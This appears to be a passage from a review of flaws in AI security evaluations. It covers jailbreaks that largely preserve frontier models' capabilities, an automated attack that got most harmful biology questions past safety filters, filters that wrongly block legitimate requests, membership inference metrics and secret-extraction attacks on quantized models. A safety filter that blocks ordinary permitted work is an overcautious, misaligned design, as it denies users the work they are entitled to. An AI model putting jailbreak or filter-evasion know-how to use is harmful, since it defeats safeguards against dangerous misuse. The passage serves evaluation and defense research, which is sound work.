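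Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was about as large for larger Llama models as for smaller ones. Newer results contradict this for more advanced models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks, mostly in biology. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, but 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort. Many of the jailbreaks disguise text with a cipher, and the stronger models were better at decoding it. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack from the UK AI Security Institute, caused a loss of only about 2% for Opus 4.6. It also got 92 to 100% of a set of harmful biology questions past Anthropic's filters.

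For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking and kept the one that gave the most accurate answers. A real attacker wouldn't know which one that was, so the true loss of accuracy may be somewhat larger. The benchmarks also consist of multiple-choice questions, and in a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Still, the results support the study's advice that developers shouldn't rely on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse. Models have improved since Opus 4.6, which makes the advice more urgent.

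### Legitimate requests that a defense blocks

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Rando and colleagues therefore hold that any evaluation of a defense has to account for how useful the model remains. Some evaluations do this. A re-test of the filter PIGuard, for example, found that it made an agent complete far fewer ordinary tasks. Other evaluations don't, such as the test of a filter that stops a chatbot from repeating its hidden instructions. Readers of such a paper can't tell whether the defense blocks only attacks or legitimate uses as well.

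Even a low rate of wrongly blocked requests matters because most requests are legitimate. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are attacks. A filter that blocks 95% of attacks and 1% of legitimate requests stops 950 attacks but blocks 9,990 legitimate requests, more than ten for every attack it stops. A filter that blocks the same share of attacks but only 0.1% of legitimate requests wrongly blocks 999. The two filters would score the same on a test set containing only attacks.

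An average rejection rate can also hide which users are most affected. The perplexity limit described earlier rejected most requests in Finnish but almost none in English, so on mostly English traffic the overall rate would be low even if the service were nearly unusable for people writing in Finnish.

### Privacy attacks and the trouble with averages

In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a trained model guesses whether a particular record was in its training data. If the data came from a clinic's patients, a correct guess could reveal a diagnosis.

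Researchers used to judge membership inference attacks, which guess whether a person's record was in a model's training data, by the share of guesses that were right. Suppose 1,000 people's records were in the training data and another 1,000 people's were not. One attack identifies ten of the first group with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, so it is right 50.25% of the time. Another is right 60% of the time but is never certain about anyone. Judged by accuracy, the first attack looks almost worthless, even though it is the only one that reveals with certainty that anyone's record was in the training data.

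*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) proposed measuring an attack's true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The attacker labels a record as training data only when confidence is above a cutoff, set so that at most, say, 0.1% of the records outside the training data are wrongly labeled. The score is the share of training records the attacker correctly labels. Most earlier attacks did poorly by this measure, while a new one, LiRA, did ten times better. LiRA trains many models with and without the record in question, then checks which group the target model's behavior more closely resembles.

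Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, argue that even this measure hides too much, because it still averages over all records. They attacked an undefended image classifier trained on 25,000 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's training set. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, LiRA correctly identified about 1,000 of the images used for training (4%) and wrongly identified about 25 of the others. They then measured the risk to each image separately, using 20,000 models trained on different random halves of the 50,000 images. At the same false-positive rate, the attack detected the most exposed image 99.9% of the time when it was in the training data.

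Suppose a defense reveals whether one particular person's record was in the training data but nothing about anyone else. That person has no privacy, yet the defense scores better as more records are included in the test.

Aerni and colleagues re-tested five defenses without training thousands of models for each, which would be impractical. They planted 500 records, such as photographs with wrong labels, designed to be about as exposed as the most exposed natural ones, and trained 64 models per defense. They also adapted the attack where needed. For example, HAMP scrambles the model's confidence scores, so they used only the model's predicted labels.

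The defenses leaked between two and more than 50 times as much on the planted records as they did on average over ordinary records. The ranking changed too. A defense called DFKD, which trains the final model only on synthetic images and not on the private ones, looked like the most private of the five on average. On the planted records it was the second worst, with 72.2% correctly named.

Aerni and colleagues compared five other defenses with DP-SGD, a training method that limits each record's influence and adds random noise. Enough noise gives a mathematical privacy guarantee but makes the model less accurate. They used so little noise that the guarantee was meaningless, and the model reached 91% accuracy. Even so, every other defense with similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much as DP-SGD.

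These tests used one collection of small images, and the planted records only approximate the most exposed real ones. The attacker could also train models on nearly the same data as the target, which few outsiders could do. The results are still good evidence that averages make privacy defenses look safer than they are for the people at greatest risk. A company that wants to know how many people an attack would expose needs the 4% average as well as the 99.9%.

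### Which model did the researchers test?

A success rate also depends on details of the tested model that papers often leave out. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers for *Chasing Shadows* and found that the most common pitfall was failing to identify the exact model. Of the 72 papers, 53 had this problem throughout and nine had it in part, but none of them mentioned it. In eight papers, researchers relied on unchecked labels from a language model, though five of the eight acknowledged this. Overall, the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found or suspected in them.

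An attack's measured success rate can depend on the exact version of the model tested. Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret and made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the secret in 4.63% of attempts and another in 16.11%, so a paper that identified the model only as "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either figure.

People often compress open models, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Compressing CodeLlama to two bits per weight raised the attack success rate from 18.21% to 69.52%, but doing the same to Llama 2 lowered it from 6.14% to 1.61%. At four bits, attacks on CodeLlama succeeded 15.49% of the time on one distributor's copy and 58.16% on another's. A company that runs a compressed model therefore can't rely on a rate measured on the original, and has no general rule for telling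 whether its own copy is safer or more vulnerable.
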